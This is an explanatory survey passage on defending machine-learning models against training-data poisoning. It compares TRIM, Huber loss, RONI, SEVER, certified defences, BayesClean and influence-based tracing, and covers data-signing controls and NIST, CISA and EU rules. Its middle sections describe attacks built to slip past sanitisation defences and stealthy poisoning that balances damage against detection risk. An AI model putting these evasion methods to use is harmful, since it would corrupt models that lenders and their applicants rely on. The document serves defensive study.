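Statistical defences work well when false records are few and look unusual, but poorly when an attacker keeps them close to the genuine data. Controls on who can change the data are more dependable against edits to stored values, but they don't help if the values were false when they arrived. Most published tests used inserted records or changed labels, so they are only indirect evidence about feature edits.

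### Methods that discard or discount records

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM alongside their regression attacks. The defender estimates how many records are false and fits a model to a random subset that leaves out that many. TRIM then keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the loss stops changing. It assumes that false records fit worse than genuine ones, that they are a minority, and that the defender knows how many there are.

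Huber loss keeps every record but limits the effect of large errors. Under the usual squared loss, a record's effect on the model grows in proportion to its error. Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, so a record's effect stops growing once its error passes a chosen threshold. This helps only if the harmful records have large errors.

Reject on negative impact (RONI), originally a method for spam filters, trains the model with and without each record and discards those that make it perform noticeably worse on a validation set. A single spam message containing every word in the dictionary could do that much damage. But in the earlier example with 5,000 records, one edit lowered the slope by only about 0.0001, which RONI would miss.

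Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for unusual gradients instead of large errors. Their method, SEVER, trains the model normally, calculates each record's gradient gᵢ, and finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most. Each record gets the score

τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

where ḡ is the average gradient. SEVER removes some of the highest-scoring records, retrains the model and repeats. False records can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point the same way, and such gradients produce high scores. The method assumes that the gradients of genuine records don't vary too widely in any direction.

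This table compares the methods on the five-record example, where the true slope is 1. Huber loss uses a threshold of 1, TRIM starts from the line fitted to all five records, and TRIM and a simplified SEVER each discard one record.

| Change to the data | Slope with no defence | Huber loss | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the last record raised from 2 to 12 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature of the last record raised from 2 to 12 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1 |
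| Feature values 0 and 2 exchanged | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1 |

All three defences help against the false label. The false feature is harder to defend against because the altered record pulls the line so close that its error is small. Huber loss therefore treats the record as a good fit, and TRIM discards the genuine record at −2 instead. SEVER catches the altered record because a record's gradient is its error multiplied by its feature value, and the false value of 12 makes the gradient large even though the error is small.

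After the exchange, TRIM discards the record with the largest error, but that record now has a feature value of 0 and doesn't affect the slope. If the defender sets the number of false records to two, TRIM removes both and recovers the slope of 1. But TRIM starts from a random subset, and if that subset contains the second, third and fourth records, it still returns a slope of 0.33.

Noise in real data makes false records harder to tell apart from genuine ones. In tests of ridge regression by Jagielski and colleagues, one attack multiplied the error on house prices by 60. Huber loss made the error 3.3 times as large as with no defence, and RONI made it 18% larger. TRIM kept the error within about 1% of the clean model's in most tests. It was also the fastest method, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data compared with nearly 16 seconds for RONI.

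TRIM needs to be given the number of false records, which a real defender wouldn't know. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tried estimates from 0% to 10% of the data. If the estimate was too low, TRIM left false records in, and if it was too high, TRIM removed useful genuine ones. Both mistakes raised the test error.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the best possible trimmed fit. With one false record for every five genuine ones, the average squared error on at least 80% of the genuine records is no more than 1.25 times the clean model's training loss. TRIM may not find that fit, as the unlucky start above shows. The guarantee also leaves out up to a fifth of the genuine records, which could include the whole group that a targeted attack is meant to harm.

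SEVER's guarantee covers an attacker who replaces a share ε of the records with anything, which is closer to what a feature editor could do. The remaining error grows with the square root of ε but doesn't depend on the number of features. The experiments only added records rather than editing existing ones. With 1% false messages in a spam dataset, SEVER's error was about 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler defences and 3% on clean data.

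Defences that discard poorly fitted records can harm the people about whom a lender has the least data, because genuine records from a rare group, like poisoned ones, often fit badly. In the hospital dataset that Koh and Liang studied, only four children remained in the training data, and such a defence might have removed some of them.

### Attacks that defeat sanitisation

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) examined data sanitisation for classifiers, including a defence that discards records too far from the centre of their class. The paper calculates an upper limit on the loss that any attacker could cause, rather than testing particular attacks. This limit is easier to calculate if the defender knows the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate them from data that may include false records, so an attacker can shift the estimates and change which records the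 defence discards.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five kinds of sanitisation in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Some detectors discard records that are far from their neighbours. If such a detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, six identical false records pass because each has a distance of zero. Other detectors measure each record's distance from a class centre or how badly a model fits it. A few false records barely change those measurements, so the attacker searches for the most damaging records that stay within the detectors' limits.

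One attack speeds up the search for false records by starting with "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data well but make many errors on the test set. The attacker then looks for records that would make training arrive at those parameters. These records can fit the decoy model well, so the defender can't find them by looking for large errors.

Adding 3% false records raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, even with the defences in place. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, sometimes made the model more vulnerable. The attacker had major advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. These were also insertion attacks, but they show that a defence tested only against attackers who ignore it may give little protection. SEVER's own tests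 included attacks of this type.

Certified defences guarantee that a model's prediction can't change if the attacker's edits stay within a stated limit. One approach divides the training records among many models and takes a majority vote. Suppose a lender assigns past loans to 100 models by loan number, and 70 vote to approve an applicant. Each altered record affects only one model, so an attacker who edits fewer than 20 records can't overturn the decision, however large the edits are. But the lender has to train 100 models, each on about 1% of the data, which usually makes them less accurate.

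*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies ordinary training by calculating limits on the parameters that could result from any allowed change to the data, including small edits to features. In the five-record example, if an attacker can move every feature value by up to 0.5, the slope can range from about 0.75 to 1.4. The prediction for a new case with a feature value of 10 must therefore lie between about 7.5 and 14. If the lender approves any score above 5, no such attack can reverse the approval.

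For larger models, calculating the exact range takes too much computation, so Sosnin and colleagues use limits that are certain to contain it but may be too wide to certify a decision that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this problem with what it describes as the first general method to give exact answers for standard training. Certificates of this kind cover feature edits directly, but only up to the assumed budget. They also measure changes from the model trained on the available data, so they can't show that those data were true.

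### Stealthy attacks and BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that most tests of regression defences assume an unrealistic attacker, who does as much damage as possible and ignores the risk of detection. Their own attacker balances the two by maximising

αL − (1 − α)R

where L is the trained model's error on clean validation data and R is the risk of detection. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. At α = 0.1, the attacker cares mostly about stealth. The researchers rescale L and R so that neither dominates because of its units.

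R is based on two lines, one above the clean regression line and one below it, each one standard deviation of the clean model's errors away. It is the false records' average loss relative to the upper line multiplied by their average loss relative to the lower line, so it is zero when the false records all lie on the upper line or all lie on the lower one. Such records look ordinary, because about a third of genuine records are at least that far from the clean line if the errors are bell-shaped, but they all pull the model in the same direction.

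The attacker alters features and labels together, so this is again only indirect evidence about feature edits. The paper describes the false records as insertions, but in its algorithm each one replaces a genuine record, so the attack also removes true data, as an edit would.

In one study, researchers tested TRIM, Huber loss, SEVER and two other methods on four datasets, with up to 45% of the training records poisoned. Proda trains models on many small random groups of records and looks for a group with no poisoned records. Debugging Using Trusted Items (DUTI) looks for the training records that most increase the error on a small set of records known to be clean. DUTI works only if the defender has such a set and it represents the cases that matter.

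| What the model predicts | Training records | Features | Trusted records for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

A defence's gain is the percentage by which it reduces the error, compared with having no defence, so a defence that raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 has a gain of −25%. Against the stealthiest attacks, at α = 0.1, most defences had negative gains. Even at α = 1, some helped only when fewer than about 15% of the records were false, and made the model worse above that. Huber loss did badly on every dataset except appliances. Most defences also did badly against attacks on small neural networks.

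The rival defences failed partly because of their settings. To cope with up to 45% false records, the researchers made these defences discard 40% of the data in every test. When only 10% of the records were false, the defences therefore discarded genuine records making up at least 30% of the dataset. This is good evidence that a badly set defence can do more harm than good, but weaker evidence that the same methods would fail with better settings. The percentages can also exaggerate the harm, because stealthy attacks raise the error less to begin with.

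TRIM has weaknesses that better settings wouldn't fix. In an artificial example, it failed when more than about 24% of the records were false, even when given their exact number. By then the false records had pulled the model so far towards them that genuine records could have larger errors than the false ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, doesn't require the defender to know how many records are false or to have a trusted set. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean μ and a variance

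σ² = noise variance + xᵀΣx

The noise variance measures how widely the labels scatter around the fitted line. In the second term, x holds the record's features and Σ describes the model's uncertainty about its weights. False records that don't follow the genuine pattern increase the estimated noise. This widens the range of labels that BayesClean accepts, so the share of data it discards depends on the attack.

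BayesClean accepts records within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged records. Against aggressive attacks with few false records, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences. It did better than most of them when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. DUTI also did well, except on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records.

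BayesClean may also discard a lot of genuine data. If the errors in a clean dataset are normally distributed, only about 38% of records lie within half a standard deviation of their predictions, so a defender who rejected every flagged record would lose about 62% of the data. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper's formula doesn't match its description. The formula compares the size of the label with the size of μ + 0.5σ, instead of measuring the distance between the label and the prediction μ. For a prediction of 1 with σ = 1, a label of 0 is a full standard deviation away, but the formula accepts it.

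The attacker in these tests also didn't tailor the false records to evade BayesClean. For the stealthiest records, the attacker aims for one standard deviation from the clean line, while BayesClean accepts only records within half a standard deviation of its own prediction. An attacker who knew this could move the records closer, though each would then do less damage. The researchers also scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real defender might not know. BayesClean's main advantage appears when a large share of the data is false. An attacker who compromised many identical sensors could falsify that much data, but this is far more than the small edits that make feature poisoning hard to notice.

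### Tracing the damage back through the model

A defender who finds a wrong prediction can try to trace it back to the training records that caused it. Influence functions seem ideal for this, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, found that ordinary influence scores often miss the altered records in deep networks. Their method looks at how the scores change instead. The defender takes one wrongly classified image, gives it a random label, and makes standard changes such as blurring, rotation and different colours. For each training image i, the method calculates

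ΔInfl = influence of i on the changed image − influence of i on the original image

The altered training images tend to lose influence after every change, while clean ones show no consistent pattern. The method flags images whose influence falls sharply after nearly every change. The defender then retrains the model without them or uses an "unlearning" method that removes their effect without training from scratch.

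The tests included the Witches' Brew attack, so these results are direct evidence about feature poisoning. The researchers altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 125 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altered images found | 19.4% | 62.4% |
| Share of flagged images that were altered | 3.3% | 2.1% |
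| Attack success after retraining without flagged images | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 91.0% | 71.9% |

The method missed most of the altered images in CIFAR-10 but still stopped the attack. When the researchers instead removed only the altered images that the method had missed, the attack succeeded every time. The attack evidently depended almost entirely on a few altered images, which the method found.

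Because precision is low, the defender also discards many good images. These percentages imply that the method flagged about 2,900 images in CIFAR-10 and 3,700 in CIFAR-100, nearly all of them clean. The models were about one percentage point less accurate than when the researchers removed only the missed images. The loss of accuracy could be larger for a rare group with few records.

Li and colleagues also tested two attacks that change both images and labels. Their method reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while the best rival methods did so in three. Among unlearning methods that need less computation, one worked about as well as full retraining, but others reduced accuracy or failed to remove the attack.

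Tracing can start only once someone has found a wrong prediction, and nobody may ever notice that an applicant was wrongly refused. Starting from a known altered training image didn't work on CIFAR-10. A lender that finds a wrong decision could compare the flagged loans with payslips and correct the false values instead of deleting whole records. The researchers tested the method only on images, so its performance on loan tables is unknown.

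A defender can also compare feature importance before and after retraining. Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) tried this in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, with a model that uses the positions of simulated drones to predict how they should form teams. They added false data to the training set and compared SHAP values from the clean and poisoned models on 100 test cases. The difference was statistically significant at 30% and 40% poisoning (p = 0.0005 and 0.0007), but not at 20% (p = 0.26).

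The result at 40% poisoning is weak support for SHAP as an early warning, because the model's accuracy had by then fallen from 91% to 63%, which an ordinary test would reveal. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and the researchers had one only because they had poisoned the data themselves. A lender could use last year's model for comparison only if that model was clean.

### Protecting and checking the data

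Controls on the data don't depend on whether an edit looks unusual or how much it affects the model. Different controls stop different attackers:

| Control | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Edits by staff or intruders who lack permission | Edits by an authorised administrator, and false data from suppliers or applicants |
| Signed versions | Changes made after signing | Values that were false before signing, and changes by someone who can sign new versions |
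| Change logs | Who changed a stored value, when, and what it was before | Values that were false on arrival, and edits by someone who can also alter the log |
| Comparison with source records | Differences between the stored data and the originals | False values in the originals |
| Independently collected test data | Damage to the finished model | Damage to groups that the test data barely cover |

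To sign a dataset, its owner calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one value, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later check that the data still match the signature. This would catch a database administrator who changed D's income after the lender signed the table. But a signature shows only that the data haven't changed since signing, so it wouldn't catch a credit bureau that falsified D's debt before signing and sending the file.

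Hash checks also protect collections of web images. If the publisher lists each picture's hash next to its link, and someone later buys an expired domain and replaces a picture, the new picture won't match the listed hash. But pictures that artists altered with Nightshade and published before the publisher made the list will pass the check.

In the loan example, the most dangerous attacker is an insider with full access, who could edit incomes, sign the altered data and remove the evidence from the change log. The lender should therefore give control of the signing key and the change log to someone who cannot edit incomes.

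By comparing training data with source records, a lender can find edits of any size, even if an attacker has only swapped two incomes. The lender doesn't have to check every row. If an attacker has altered 200 of 10,000 incomes, checking a random 150 against payslips gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one edit. If only 20 have been altered, the lender needs to check about 1,400 for the same chance. It could start with the records where influence functions suggest an edit would do the most damage, since an attacker may have chosen the same ones. A mismatch may be an honest mistake, but a change log can help show what happened.

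Payslips also help against applicants who misstate their incomes and brokers who coach them, but only if the lender gets the payslips directly from employers, so that applicants can't forge them. To check data from a supplier such as the credit bureau, the lender needs a separate source, perhaps statements from the banks that hold the debts.

Independent test data can reveal the damage from an attack, though not prevent it, before the lender starts using the model if the data include enough cases from vulnerable groups.

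### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 voluntary guidance on attacks against machine learning treats targeted poisoning as especially hard to defend against. It recommends combining access controls with data sanitisation, and checking where datasets came from and whether anyone has changed them. It also discusses differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record by adding randomness to training, but usually makes the model less accurate.

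The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the joint guidance *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency and other partners in May 2025. This guidance is also advisory, and it gives more detail about data controls. It advises organisations to use trusted sources, track the origin of data, and keep a signed record of changes that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. It also recommends hashes to detect changes in storage or transfer, digital signatures for revised data, and access controls.

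Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must know where the data came from and manage how they collect and prepare it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, but developers don't have to prove that every value is true.

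Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, but it doesn't prescribe TRIM, signatures or any other particular method.

Neither article's duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
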